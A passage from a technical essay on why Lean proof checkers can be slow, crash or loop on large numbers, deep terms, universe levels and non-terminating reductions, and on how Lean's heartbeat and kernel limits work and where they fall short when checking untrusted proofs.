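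Trying everything can also be slow. When Courant and Leroy compared a deeply nested expression with an identical copy, Rocq took about 0.00002 seconds, while their full version took 0.15 seconds because it kept exploring the results of unfolding the functions. They expect such cases to be rare in practice. Their timings come from small artificial examples, and they have proved that the algorithm's answers are correct but not that it always gives one.

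A cleverer strategy can't remove the worst cases, either. Statman proved in 1979 that the problem is "not elementary recursive", even for a much simpler language than Lean's. This means that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^n}$ or $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds the time in terms of the size $n$ of the two expressions, so a short proof can take even longer than exponential time to check.

### When a comparison fails

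If two arguments are equal, applying the same function to them gives equal results, and the checker can stop. If the arguments differ, the results may still be equal, as `dropArg` shows, so the checker has to unfold the function and continue comparing. It may then encounter the same comparison that just failed.

Checking time can grow quickly. Courant and Leroy define a function $f_0$ that returns its argument unchanged, a function $f_1$ that applies $f_0$ twice, a function $f_2$ that applies $f_1$ twice, and so on up to $f_4$. All of these functions return their argument unchanged, but $f_4$ applies $f_0$ sixteen times to do so. Comparing $f_4(0)$ with $f_4(0)$ takes no time, because the two sides are identical. Now suppose a checker has to compare $f_4(0)$ with $f_4(1)$, and it compares the arguments first and keeps no record of failed comparisons.

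Let $c_k$ be the number of times it compares 0 with 1 in the course of comparing $f_k(0)$ with $f_k(1)$. For $f_0$ it does so twice, once as the arguments and once after unfolding. For a larger $k$, it first compares 0 with 1 as the arguments, which fails. It then unfolds both sides and has to compare

$$f_{k-1}(f_{k-1}(0)) \quad\text{with}\quad f_{k-1}(f_{k-1}(1)).$$

The arguments are now $f_{k-1}(0)$ and $f_{k-1}(1)$. Each comparison of these costs $c_{k-1}$, and the checker makes it $c_{k-1}$ times while it works through the outer function. So

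$$c_0 = 2, \qquad c_k = 1 + c_{k-1}^2,$$

which gives 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for $f_1$ to $f_4$. One more definition raises the number to about 210 billion, or nearly six hours at ten million comparisons a second. Each further line roughly squares the count.

Yet comparing $f_4(0)$ with $f_4(1)$ involves only 31 different pairs of applications. The official kernel records failed comparisons so that it doesn't repeat them. According to the guide for checker writers, such a record is critical for performance.

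Failed comparisons are also more sensitive to order. A checker has to compare both components to confirm that two pairs are equal, so the order usually matters little, but one differing component is enough to show that they differ. Courant and Leroy had Rocq compare two pairs, each containing a Boolean and a large power of two, that differed in both components. Rocq compares the last components first. When the Booleans were last, it found the difference in about four millionths of a second. When the powers of two were last, it took 0.61 seconds, around 150,000 times as long, because it had to compare them first.

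Lean's official checker seems to compare the components in the opposite order. It rejects the false equation in 41.2 milliseconds in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/refute-cheap-first"*, where the Booleans come first. It takes 180 milliseconds in the arena's *Test "perf/refute-cheap-last"*, where the components are swapped into the order that is better for the other system.

Order can occasionally affect checking time for true equations too. If Rocq unfolds a function in one component of a pair, it no longer has the original form when it reaches the other component, so it can't detect that the two sides were identical there. In Courant and Leroy's example, swapping the components raised the time from 0.00003 to 0.078 seconds. Lean's official kernel doesn't seem to have this weakness. It takes 45.0 milliseconds on both Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/folded-constant-first"* and the swapped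 version.

The asymmetry affects whether a timeout counts as evidence against a proof. When a generator writes `rfl` for a false equation, no shortcut can confirm it, and the checker may have to compute until it finds a difference. Some invalid proofs are therefore likely to take longer to check than similar valid ones. But valid proofs also contain failed comparisons, as `dropArg` shows, so a slow check is at best weak evidence that a proof is invalid.

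### Reports from Lean users

The tests so far were designed to make checkers slow. Lean users have also run into exponential growth by accident, though mostly in the elaborator, before the kernel had anything to check.

In *What is the elaborator doing in this example*, Hughes (2023) gave a fully explicit reflexivity proof that removing the duplicates from a list of nine zeros leaves a list with one zero. The kernel checked it instantly, but the elaborator took three seconds, and each additional zero made it about three times slower. At that rate, a list of twenty zeros would take about six days.

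Mauricio Collares pointed out that in cases like this the recorded times halve from one step to the next, as if Lean were doing each step twice. A change that Lean's developers were already testing made Hughes's example about 2.5 times faster, but each extra successor still tripled the time. Collares then filed the remaining growth as a separate issue. When Hughes asked why the kernel was so much faster than the elaborator, Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, said there was no fundamental reason. The elaborator is more complex, which makes caching harder to add.

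The elaborator and the kernel can also differ in speed because they compare expressions in different ways. Lean's documentation describes a special rule that the elaborator now uses to compare the values of floating-point literals directly. Without this rule, lazy delta reduction would unfold both sides in lockstep, which can take exponential time, although the kernel decides the same comparisons quickly.

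In another case, the growth came from facts that the proof didn't use. In *Performance issue*, Manthe (2024) reduced a slow project to a small theorem with several copies of an unused hypothesis, each containing a short automatically generated proof. The time for the last line seemed to grow exponentially with the number of copies, even though that line was only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

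A variant with `let` had the same problem, and replacing `let` with `have` fixed it. Both commands name a value, but `let` allows Lean to unfold the name later, while `have` hides the value. This suggests that the elaborator was repeatedly examining the contents of proofs unnecessarily. Manthe filed an issue, but the discussion ended without a fix or a workaround for the original theorem. A few weeks later, Bailey (2024), in *Slow elaboration of lets*, reported a similar slowdown in code with many `let` lines that contained small proofs. Here too, replacing `let` with `have` fixed the problem, and the code elaborated immediately.

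*Exponential blowup in compilation time* (Aniva, 2025) reports exponential growth in the time Lean took to compile code that repeated the same two lines. A profiler recorded 78 MB of data about the run with two repetitions, 8 GB with three and 80 GB with four. Replacing part of a pattern with two dots, which tell Lean to ignore the details, made compilation a couple of hundred times faster. In the same file, adding two lines cut the time for one test from 5.71 seconds to 0.52. The discussion ended after a Lean developer asked whether the new compiler in the next version would solve the problem, and nobody found the cause of the growth.

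A gate that accepts source files, as Comparator does, needs a separate time limit for the build because elaboration can be slow. If a gate accepts only export files, the submitter has to do the elaboration, however long it takes.

Michelland (2022) reported a case in which the kernel was the slow stage. The theorem was that an expression about a small program equals itself, and using the tactic `unfold` on it was extremely slow. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, found that the tactic had produced its proof without difficulty, but the kernel then reduced the expressions before trying the comparison that would have shown they were equal. He fixed the problem by changing the kernel.

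## Large numbers, deep recursion, universe levels and reduction that never ends

All the slow checks so far would eventually finish, and for most of them the main problem is time. Other proofs run into different limits. A short expression can stand for a number too large to fit in memory, and a deeply nested term can overflow the stack, where a program keeps track of unfinished work. Lean's universe levels, the indices that give a type's height in the type hierarchy, can force a checker to work through exponentially many cases. A few well-formed terms also have a reduction that never ends.

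### Numbers that fill the memory

A checker can store a number as repeated successors of zero, like the $S(S(0))$ in the first section, but 1,000,000 then takes a million successors. In binary, it takes 20 bits.

Lean 3 treated natural numbers as repeated successors of zero. In 2021, Yakov Pechersky warned a user on the Lean community's chat forum that this would make huge numbers blow up. Gabriel Ebner replied that this was true of Lean 3, but that Lean 4's kernel should use GMP, a standard library for arithmetic on large integers.

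The kernel uses binary arithmetic only for its built-in operations. These include addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, remainders, powers, greatest common divisors, comparisons and some bit operations, such as shifts.

Binary has a limit too. The expression `2^(2^40)` is eight characters long, and its value in binary is a one followed by $2^{40}$ zeros. Just writing that down takes

$$\frac{2^{40}\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 2^{37}\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{GiB}.$$

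Replacing the 40 with 20 reduces this to 128 KiB, so changing one digit turns a harmless expression into one that most computers can't evaluate. With 35 instead, the number alone would fill the 4,096 MB of memory in Axiom's example.

Lean guards against such accidents by limiting the size of exponents. In a 2025 discussion, Jovan Gerbscheid described a change that introduced this safe exponentiation in the kernel and in the elaborator's evaluator. The default limit is 256, and authors can change it with `exponentiation.threshold`. The elaborator would therefore not evaluate the $2^{65536}$ in the Ackermann theorem until the author raised the limit.

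The option doesn't protect a gate, because it is set in the source file and a checker that reads only the export file doesn't receive it. Each checker needs its own bound. In an earlier discussion, Gerbscheid had considered the more drastic remedy of stopping Lean from unfolding powers at all, but then noted that this can't be set in the kernel.

A bound on the exponent is also a poor measure of the danger. The number $a^b$ has about $b \log_2 a$ bits, and Eric Wieser found it strange that Lean limits $b$ instead of this product. Compiled Lean code, which has a separate guard, panics when someone asks for 1 to the power $10^{1024}$, although the answer is 1. In the other direction, exponents of 256 are enough to reach the 128 GiB number:

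$$\Big(\big(\big((2^{256})^{256}\big)^{256}\big)^{256}\Big)^{256} = 2^{256^5} = 2^{2^{40}}.$$

An author can also build a huge number without using powers. If `s0` is 2 and each later definition multiplies the previous one by itself, then `s40` is $2^{2^{40}}$ again. The guard catches honest mistakes, but anyone running a gate still needs a memory limit on the whole process.

Honest mistakes happen, especially with competition mathematics. The 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad asked contestants for the value of $A(4,1981)$, where $A$ is the Ackermann function. The answer is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3. In 2023, David Renshaw found that Lean accepted `rfl` as a proof that the tower equals itself, since it could match the two sides without evaluating them. The same proof failed when the subtraction was included, but worked again when Renshaw replaced subtraction with a copy under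 a different name. Carneiro guessed that the cause was the kernel's special handling of subtraction. Lean presumably tried to turn the tower into a numeral so that it could use the built-in operation, which works for 7 minus 3, but the tower is far too large.

Lean Kernel Arena has a test for this kind of trap, a valid 315 KB file called `nat-shift-huge`. Shifting a binary number $k$ places to the left multiplies it by $2^k$, so shifting 1 by $2^{40}$ places gives the 128 GiB number without any exponent for a guard to inspect. To judge by its name, the test involves a shift by some enormous amount. The 36 checkers in the current round handle it as follows:

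| Result on `nat-shift-huge` | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Accept | 23 |
| Decline | 5 |
| Reject | 4 |
| Crash | 2 |
| Timeout | 2 |

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the official checker accepts the file in 62.7 milliseconds with 93.8 MB of memory. It needs 92.2 MB for a file with one basic definition, so it evidently avoids writing out the huge number. One of the two that crash is sokonanoda, which accepts every other valid test and checks Mathlib about 23 times as fast as the official checker. Nanoclo, another fast checker, rejects no other valid proof. Speed on ordinary mathematics therefore doesn't predict whether a checker can handle an extremely large number.

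Built-in arithmetic also adds to the code that people have to trust, because every shortcut must agree with the definition it replaces. One invalid proof described by Lean Kernel Arena exploits a disagreement by altering the rule for recursion on natural numbers so that it always returns the value for zero. Built-in arithmetic still gives the right answers for numerals, but the altered rule gives different answers for variables, and together they yield a contradiction. It is one of the contradictions that nanoda used to accept.

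Lean4Lean guards against such tricks by checking that the basic definitions are the ones it expects, but this check is sensitive to the version of Lean, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. The checker tenet-jvm gives a wrong verdict on only two tests, both involving the binary logarithm. It rejects the valid file and accepts the invalid one. The tests' names contain "not-native", so tenet-jvm probably uses a built-in logarithm where it should follow the definition in the file.

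### Terms too deep for the call stack

A proof term is a tree, and the natural way to process a tree is with a function that calls itself on each branch. While an inner call runs, the computer has to keep track of where the outer call left off. It stores this information on the call stack, a region of memory whose maximum size is fixed and usually much smaller than the machine's total memory.

The stack a checker needs depends on how deeply the term is nested. The tree `t40` from the previous section has over a trillion leaves, but a checker walking through it never has more than about 40 calls pending, so it runs out of time rather than stack. A number written as 100,000 nested successors takes little work at each level, but all 100,000 calls may have to stay open until the innermost one returns, so the checker can run out of stack instead.

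According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda's source code fixes the stack size at 16 MiB, and the Arena's maintainers patch this to 256 MiB because some tests need deeper recursion. If each pending call takes half a kilobyte, the patch raises the limit from 32,768 calls to 524,288. An operator who installs nanoda without the patch has a checker that fails on proofs the Arena's copy can handle.

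Lean tries to stop before the stack overflows, with a "deep recursion" error when little space remains. The elaborator also counts nested calls and reports when it reaches its maximum recursion depth, which authors can raise. This count is the same on every machine, but the stack space each call takes depends on the compiler and the build.

After an orderly stop of this kind, the program is still running, so it can report which declaration caused the trouble, return the exit code for "declined" and go on to the next proof. In a crash, the operating system or an emergency routine ends the program, along with any other checks in the same process. The operator may learn only that the program crashed.

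In October 2025, Julian Berman posted a small example that crashed Lean when it ran the automatic tactic `grind`. The example has two functions, $f$ and $g$. The function $g$ satisfies $g(0) = 0$ and $g(n+1) = 2^{g(n)}$, so its values are 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, $2^{65536}$ and so on. The theorem states that $f(0,0) = g(0) - 1$, which on the natural numbers means $f(0,0) = 0$. It is false, because the only assumption about $f$ is that $f(x,y) = f(x, f(x,y))$, and a function that always returns 5 satisfies that. `grind` should have reported that it couldn't find a proof, but Lean printed "Stack overflow detected" and aborted. Berman's trace pointed to the subtraction of large numbers and to powers of integers. Because the crash happened in a tactic, it can affect only a gate that builds source files.

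Some crashes are more serious than a stack overflow. The official kernel once assumed that an unfolding step always succeeds. If a constant in the file had the wrong number of level parameters, the step failed and the kernel corrupted its own memory, according to Lean Kernel Arena's notes on a regression test for the bug. A program with corrupted memory may do anything, including report success. It makes sense for the operator to keep any submission that crashes the checker and have someone examine it, even if they would simply rerun one that timed out.

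It is also easy to misreport a crash. The Arena's setup for nanoda can't distinguish a rejected proof from other failures, so it reports them all as rejections. nanoda currently rejects no valid test with the larger stack, but with the original one, a valid proof that overflowed the stack would presumably have been reported as invalid.

### Comparing universe levels

Every expression in Lean has a type, including types themselves. The number 3 has type `Nat`, `Nat` has type `Type 0`, `Type 0` has type `Type 1`, and so on. A type that contained itself would lead to a paradox, much like the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. To avoid this, the kernel assigns each type a universe level and checks that the levels fit together. Level 0 is for propositions, level 1 is for ordinary types such as `Nat`, and higher levels are for types of types.

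A definition may leave its levels open as variables, so that a single definition of lists works for every kind of element. The kernel then has to calculate with expressions such as $u + 1$ and $\max(u, v)$. Functions and statements beginning "for all" need a further operation:

$$\mathrm{imax}(u, v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v = 0,\\ \max(u, v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The special case is needed because a statement about all natural numbers ranges over a type at level 1 but is still a proposition, so its level should be 0. Setting $\mathrm{imax}(1, 0) = 0$ ensures this.

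When the kernel compares two levels, the result has to hold for all values of the variables. This is easy with $\max$, because $\max(a,b) \le c$ holds exactly when $a \le c$ and $b \le c$. With $\mathrm{imax}(u,v)$, the answer depends on whether $v$ is zero, so if $v$ is a variable, the checker has to consider both cases. Ten such variables give up to 1,024 combinations, and forty give up to about 1.1 trillion. Checking them takes hardly any memory, so the checker runs out of time first.

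A cleverer method can't avoid this in every case unless P = NP, because level comparisons can encode logic puzzles. Let the variables be switches, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Then $\mathrm{imax}(2, \max(x,y))$ is 2 if at least one of two switches is on, while $\mathrm{imax}(\mathrm{imax}(2,x),y)$ reaches 2 only if both are. Now consider the comparison

$$\mathrm{imax}(2, \max(x,y)) \;\le\; \max\big(\mathrm{imax}(\mathrm{imax}(2,x),y),\, x,\, y\big).$$

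It fails exactly when some setting has one switch on and the other off. For example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The extra $x$ and $y$ on the right prevent values above 1 from breaking the inequality. Longer expressions of the same kind can combine any number of conditions, each requiring at least one switch in some group to be on, or at least one to be off. Deciding whether some setting meets all of them is monotone satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

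The difficulty comes from $\mathrm{imax}$. *Loop-checking and the uniform word problem for join-semilattices with an inflationary endomorphism* (Bezem and Coquand, 2022) gives a polynomial-time method for constraints that use only successors and $\max$. Rocq is closer to this case, because it traditionally keeps propositions apart from its level variables and so needs no $\mathrm{imax}$. Yoan Géran has described canonical forms for levels with $\mathrm{imax}$, so that two levels can be tested for equality by checking whether their forms are identical. But by the argument about switches, computing these forms must sometimes be slow unless P = NP.

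None of this seems to slow ordinary proofs. People rarely write definitions with more than a few level variables, and five variables give at most 32 cases. The slowdowns that Lean users reported (see the previous section) had other causes, and none of the Arena's 46 performance tests is about levels. But a submitter can declare any number of variables, so a constructed file could seriously slow a checker that splits cases.

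The official checker seems to avoid some of this work by using an incomplete comparison. According to Lean Kernel Arena, it rejects two of the Arena's corner cases, `imax-nested-absorption` and `imax-right-successor`, in 32 milliseconds each, about as long as it takes on the simplest tests. Both files are about 800 bytes. Of the 36 checkers, 24 accept the first file and 25 accept the second.

Shortcuts in the other direction are dangerous. A checker must never accept

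$$\mathrm{imax}(u,v) + 1 \le \mathrm{imax}(u,v),$$

which for $u = v = 0$ says that $1 \le 0$. As Lean Kernel Arena explains, a checker that compares only the arguments of the two $\mathrm{imax}$ expressions and forgets the added 1 will accept it. An attacker can then define a function that moves any type down one level, and use it to turn a proof of "true" into a proof of "false". The checker nanoda had this fault as well. A related invalid proof exploits a mistake in simplifying levels to pass off the type of Booleans as a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so "true" and "false" become equal too. Every checker in the current round rejects both files, but a developer who speeds up the comparison of levels runs the risk of reintroducing such a hole.

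### What no checker can decide

Carneiro proved in *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019) that Lean's definitional equality is undecidable, which means that any program that checks whether two expressions are definitionally equal will, for some pairs, give a wrong answer or never stop. A computer with unlimited time and memory could handle large numbers, deep terms and long case distinctions, but it still could not correctly decide every equality the kernel might have to check.

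The proof encodes the halting problem in an equation. For any computer program $M$, it defines a search over the program's steps. If $M$ has halted by step $n$, the search returns 0, and otherwise it moves on to step $n + 1$. Lean accepts this recursive definition only with a proof that the recursion ends, and there may be no such proof. But the author can state a theorem that assumes one. The assumption is, in effect, that nobody can count upwards forever. This is false, but a theorem can have false assumptions.

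Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so the assumed proof works as well as a real one, and the rules of definitional equality let the search take another step whenever one is needed. The search is therefore definitionally equal to 0 exactly when $M$ halts. A checker that could always decide whether this equation holds would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed in 1936 no program can do.

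A checker without limits must therefore either follow every such search and run forever on some inputs, or skip some steps and miss some equations that hold. Lean's kernel skips steps in this case, since it doesn't unfold the recursion when all it has is an assumed proof. This doesn't let in any false theorems, but the kernel can miss an equation that follows from ones it accepts. Three of the Arena's corner cases, `alg-conv-trans-acc` and two variants, appear to test this with expressions $a$, $b$ and $c$. The official checker accepts the variants, presumably $a = b$ and $b = c$, and rejects the direct comparison of $a$ with $c$.

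### A term that reduces to itself

Refusing those steps doesn't guarantee that the kernel always stops. Reduction can go on forever in type theories with some of Lean's features, as Abel and Coquand showed in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (2020). Benjamin Werner had conjectured in 2008 that a theory of this kind has normalization, meaning that the reduction of every well-typed term ends.

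A version of their counterexample fits into a few lines. Let $\top$ be the proposition that every proposition implies itself, so a proof of $\top$ takes a proposition $A$ and a proof of $A$ and returns a proof of $A$. Define two terms:

- $\delta$ takes a proof $z$ of $\top$. It applies $z$ to the proposition $\top \to \top$ and the identity function $\mathrm{id}$, then applies the result to $z$ itself.
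- $\omega$ is an odd proof of $\top$. Given a proposition $A$ and a proof of it, $\omega$ returns $\delta$, converted from a proof of $\top \to \top$ into a proof of $A$.

The conversion is legitimate because both propositions are true, and one of Lean's standard axioms makes propositions equal if each implies the other. Now apply $\delta$ to $\omega$:

$$\delta(\omega) \;\to\; \omega(\top \to \top,\ \mathrm{id})(\omega) \;\to\; \mathrm{convert}(\delta)(\omega) \;\to\; \delta(\omega).$$

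In the last step, the conversion is from $\top \to \top$ to itself, so the kernel drops it. After three steps, the term has returned to its original form. A checker that keeps reducing it will use processor time for as long as the operator allows, and may never need more memory.

A checker could easily catch this particular loop by looking for a repeated expression. That test would miss loops whose expressions keep changing, and no detector works for all loops because the halting problem is undecidable.

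A term whose reduction never ends can keep a checker running, but it doesn't make Lean inconsistent and can't make the checker accept a false theorem. In the discussion thread for *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro describes a model of Lean's type theory in standard set theory with additional large universes, in which "false" has no proof.

The kernel also seldom needs to reduce a term like $\delta(\omega)$, because the term is a proof and the kernel compares proofs by their statements. Problems arise when the kernel has to reduce the proof itself. For example, a proof of "P and Q" consists of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and Lean has a function that takes such a proof apart. To apply this function, the kernel reduces the proof until the two components appear. In 2023, Arthur Adjedj compared how the kernel and the elaborator handle the function. One example applies it to a non-terminating term named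 Omega, and a code comment marks the kernel's reduction as an infinite loop.

### Loops or merely slow

The Arena has two tests that look very much like this, `eta-struct-major-and-no-whnf` and `eta-struct-major-no-whnf`. The first is the 24 KB file on which the official checker timed out in the discussion of the no-verdict view, and the second is slightly larger, at 32 KB. The official checker times out on that one too. It isn't the only one:

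| Result on `eta-struct-major-no-whnf` | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Accept | 15 |
| Timeout | 13 |
| Reject | 4 |
| Decline | 3 |
| Crash | 1 |

Several clues suggest that the official checker would never finish. "Whnf" is short for weak head normal form, the stage at which a term's outermost part will no longer change. The loop above never reaches that stage, so the name describes a term whose reduction never ends.

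The results on a related test, `eta-struct-major-and`, also fit. The official checker rejects it in 33.6 milliseconds. It seems to reduce the proof, find no pair of components and give up. If the reduction never ended, the checker would never reach that last step.

A checker can avoid the problem by treating any proof $h$ of "P and Q" as the pair of its components, $(h.1, h.2)$, before it reduces anything. This rule is called eta for structures, hence the first half of the tests' names. All 15 checkers that accept the 32 KB file also accept `eta-struct-major-and`, as they should if they apply the rule. They include the official checker's nightly build from November 2026. According to Lean Kernel Arena, vow-lean-kernel, which isn't especially fast, accepts the file in 1.12 seconds. So a short computation is enough to check the file, and the official checker most probably loops because it performs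 a different one.

Lean has no complete specification apart from the official kernel, so whether accepting or rejecting is correct remains open. When the Arena started, Breitner expected to find more cases where it is unclear whether the official kernel's behaviour is "just an implementation choice, or part of the checker contract".

Without clues like these, a very long run is poor evidence of a loop. In October 2023, a Mathlib developer tried Lean4Lean on the whole library. A checker based on the official kernel took 21 minutes, but Lean4Lean was still running after eight hours, when the developer stopped it. Carneiro suspected a bug and found a fault in the caching. A later attempt lacked some of his fixes, which hadn't yet reached the public version, and the developer gave up after nine hours. According to the thread on *Lean4Lean*, the run finished once the fixes were in place, and the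 slowest theorem took 35 seconds.

Carneiro designed Lean4Lean on the assumption that reduction might never end. Proving that it always ends would require what he called "stupendously large ordinals", infinite numbers used to measure how far a computation is from finishing. Since Lean stops after a timeout or a deep recursion error, he gave Lean4Lean a step limit instead of proving that reduction ends. The first version allowed 1,000 iterations wherever the code wasn't certain to finish by itself. He chose that number somewhat arbitrarily and said a determined author could easily exceed it. With the limit in place, he can hope to prove inside Lean that the checker always stops and accepts only valid proofs.

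Lean Kernel Arena lists Lean4Lean as rejecting the 24 KB file after 91.2 milliseconds. This is odd because Lean4Lean is a close translation of the official kernel and might be expected to loop where the original does. It may have reached its step limit and reported an error, which the Arena recorded as a rejection.

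## What Lean's heartbeats and kernel limits stop, and what they miss

Lean can stop slow code with an error that begins "(deterministic) timeout" and reports that Lean has reached its maximum number of heartbeats. But on the two files that seem to make the official checker loop, the checker kept running until the Lean Kernel Arena stopped it.

The heartbeat limit mainly helps authors notice slow code as they write it. Sebastian Ullrich called it "mostly for interactive use" when he answered a question from van Doorn (2022), in *timeout at 'whnf' in forallTelescope*. The limit has several gaps when an operator uses it in a gate, which has to restrain proofs from strangers.

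### What a heartbeat counts

Dorais (2021) kept reaching the heartbeat limit while moving code from Lean 3 to Lean 4, and asked in *Heartbeats* what a heartbeat measures. Leonardo de Moura answered that Lean counts allocations of small objects, in thousands. Lean makes such an allocation whenever it builds something like an expression. Most of the work on a proof is building expressions, so the count is a rough measure of effort.

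Two years later, Kyle Miller looked at the heartbeat counter in Lean's runtime and found that it also goes up when Lean compares expressions. Each thread (a strand of work that a program runs in parallel) has its own counter. Miller reported this in *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, a discussion started by Morrison (2023).

The internal counter goes up by one at a time, but authors write their limits in thousands. According to Lean's documentation, programmers should therefore divide the raw count by 1,000 before comparing it with a limit. The default limit is 200,000 heartbeats, or 200 million units on the internal counter. *lean-toolchain 0.1.16*, a package on docs.rs for programs that embed Lean, uses the same default to match Lean 4.29.1.

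A limit in seconds would be easier to understand, but it would depend on the machine, as the limit in the magma challenge does. Lean 3 already counted memory allocations to avoid that dependence. Its help text, quoted in a reply to Ericson (2020), *What is a deterministic timeout*, described the count as a "deterministic way of interrupting long running tasks".

The count is repeatable only while everything else stays the same. Morrison complained that people set the limit for a slow proof as low as it would go, for example at 1,643,256. A small change elsewhere in Mathlib could then push the proof over its limit and give whoever made the change an error in a file they hadn't touched. Morrison suggested doubling the default until it was large enough, which gives 3,200,000 here. Others thought this left too much room, and the discussion moved towards a margin of about 20 percent. A gate therefore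 needs fixed versions of Lean and its libraries, because an update can otherwise change which proofs finish.

Someone in the same discussion asked why authors shouldn't set the limit to ten billion and forget about it. Mario Carneiro replied that they would miss an opportunity for review if the proof's resource use later rose sharply. Mathlib's maintainers treat a raised limit as a sign that a proof may need rewriting. This works because the authors want their proofs to be fast, or at least have to submit them for review.

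### How the elaborator applies the limit

The heartbeat counter can stop a computation only if running code compares it with the limit. Lean's elaborator does this in a function called `Core.checkSystem`. When Aniva (2024) asked in *Execute monad with timeout* how to run Lean code with a timeout, Ullrich explained that the heartbeat limit works if the code calls this function often enough. Lean's basic functions for handling expressions all do.

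Each call tests whether

$$\text{count now} - \text{count at the start} > 1000 \times \text{limit}.$$

In current versions, Lean stores the starting count, the "start" in this formula, in a field called `initHeartbeats`, so it can give each command, such as a definition or a theorem, a fresh allowance without resetting the counter. This explains two statements that seem to conflict. De Moura told Dorais that Lean resets the counter before each command, while Miller found that the counter only ever goes up.

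Programs that use Lean as a library have to choose where the heartbeat count starts. Van Doorn ran a function on every declaration in a version of Mathlib. The function did almost nothing on each one, but the run timed out at 50,000 heartbeats because all the calls shared one allowance. Van Doorn had expected a separate allowance for each call.

Instance search is the part of elaboration that works out, for example, which addition a plus sign stands for. It has its own limit, `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats`. A third option, `maxRecDepth`, sets the maximum recursion depth. Raising it doesn't enlarge the call stack, so an author who raises it too far can cause a crash where Lean would otherwise have reported an error.

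### What reaches the kernel

In an older version of Lean's source code, the function that adds a declaration reads the elaborator's heartbeat limit, `maxHeartbeats`, from the current options and passes it to the kernel with the declaration. In the documentation from November 2026, the kernel function also takes a maximum recursion depth and an optional cancel token, which another part of the program can use to signal the kernel to stop.

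It is less clear what the kernel counts. Miller found a second counter in Lean, which goes up each time the C++ routine `check_system()` runs. Because the kernel is written in C++, its limit may apply to this counter. If so, a kernel heartbeat isn't a thousand allocations, and the same numerical limit allows different amounts of work in the two stages.

Four of the kernel's errors concern resources: a deterministic timeout, excessive memory use, deep recursion and an interruption from outside. A gate that records every kernel error as a rejection will therefore misreport some valid proofs as invalid.

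Deep recursion errors can depend on small details. Silváši (2025), in *Deep recursion with defeq*, posted a theorem about 64-bit arithmetic whose proof was its own hypothesis, written slightly differently. It failed with "(kernel) deep recursion detected" when the theorem mentioned the number 34,367. A nearly identical theorem about 34,368 passed until Silváši removed a type annotation. Mitra (2026), in *v4.27.0-rc1*, reported the same error for a theorem about the first element of a list built from 20,000 zeros. Mitra was surprised because the proof never unfolded the list.

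A proof can use little time in the elaborator and a lot in the kernel. *Timeout in the kernel* (Baanen, 2022) describes a Lean 3 proof that elaborated in less than half a second and then timed out. A debugger showed that the timeout came from a definitional equality check in the kernel, about 150 calls deep. Baanen also learned that the kernel apparently started with a fresh heartbeat counter because it ran in a new thread. A proof could therefore use nearly the whole limit in the elaborator and then again in the kernel.

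Lean also has an option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that makes it add a declaration without checking it in the kernel. According to Lean's documentation, the function behind this option is meant as a temporary way around kernel performance problems, and it compromises soundness because the kernel can no longer catch an invalid proof from a faulty tactic. A submitter can set the option in a source file, so a successful build isn't enough to accept a proof. The finished proof has to be checked again without the submitter's options.

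### Limits when a finished proof is replayed

Checking a finished proof again is called replaying it. The replaying program reads the stored declarations and passes them to the kernel one after another. Lean has had its own tool for this, `leanchecker`, in every release since version 4.28.0. Lean's *Deprecated*, the notice that retired the separate tool `lean4checker`, gives a command for rechecking all of Mathlib from nothing:

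```
lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib
```

The notice lists no setting for time, heartbeats or memory. Comparator's configuration file has none either. According to Reservoir, its fields specify the two files, the theorems, any definitions to fill in, the permitted axioms and whether to run the nanoda checker.

During a replay from an export file, a `set_option` line in the submitted source has no effect, because export files don't contain options. The submitter therefore can't raise the limit, but the replaying program might not set one.

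The two looping files suggest that replay often runs without an effective heartbeat limit. Lean Kernel Arena replays them with the official kernel, and a loop that keeps reducing a term also keeps building expressions and passing through the kernel's checks. Any heartbeat limit low enough to be reached would have ended the run with an error, which the Arena would not have listed as a timeout. The Arena's setup therefore seems to have no such limit, or a very high one. `leanchecker` and Comparator may behave differently, but a gate's operator would be unwise to count on them to stop.

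The official checker used 9.9 GB of memory on Mathlib and 7.8 GB on a valid 1.2 MB test file, so the kernel evidently didn't raise its error for excessive memory at any ordinary size.

An operator who is willing to change the replaying program can easily add a heartbeat limit, because the kernel function already takes one as an argument. This limit would be reproducible and the submitter couldn't change it, but it would still leave some of the gaps below.

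### Ways around the heartbeat limit

The simplest way to escape the limit during a build is to switch it off. Dorais did this for innocent reasons, to get some old code working before making it efficient:

```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 0
set_option synthInstance.maxHeartbeats 0
```

Zero means no limit. The older source code passed the same setting to the kernel, so the first line removed the kernel's limit too. Searching submissions for `set_option` won't catch every change to the limit, because code in the file can change it without using that text. In *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, Qian (2024) changed the limit from inside a program to give each test in a long series 51,200 heartbeats, and reset the starting count with the function `withCurrHeartbeats`. A hostile submitter can repeat both steps in a loop.

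A program that hosts Lean can cap the heartbeat limit that callers can request. One package documented on docs.rs sets the cap at 1,000 times the default, which still allows 200 million heartbeats.

Code that never calls `checkSystem` doesn't even need to change the limit. A source file can contain this:

```lean
def spin : IO Unit := do
  while true do
    pure ()

#eval spin
```

The last line tells Lean to run the program during the build. The program loops forever and never checks the heartbeat counter. Ordinary tactics can have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the discussion that Aniva started, Eric Wieser wanted to write part of an arithmetic tactic as a pure function, so that he could prove things about it, and still be able to interrupt it. Only code in `CoreM`, Lean's basic setting for code that handles proofs, has access to heartbeats, so he would have had to connect the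 function to them himself.

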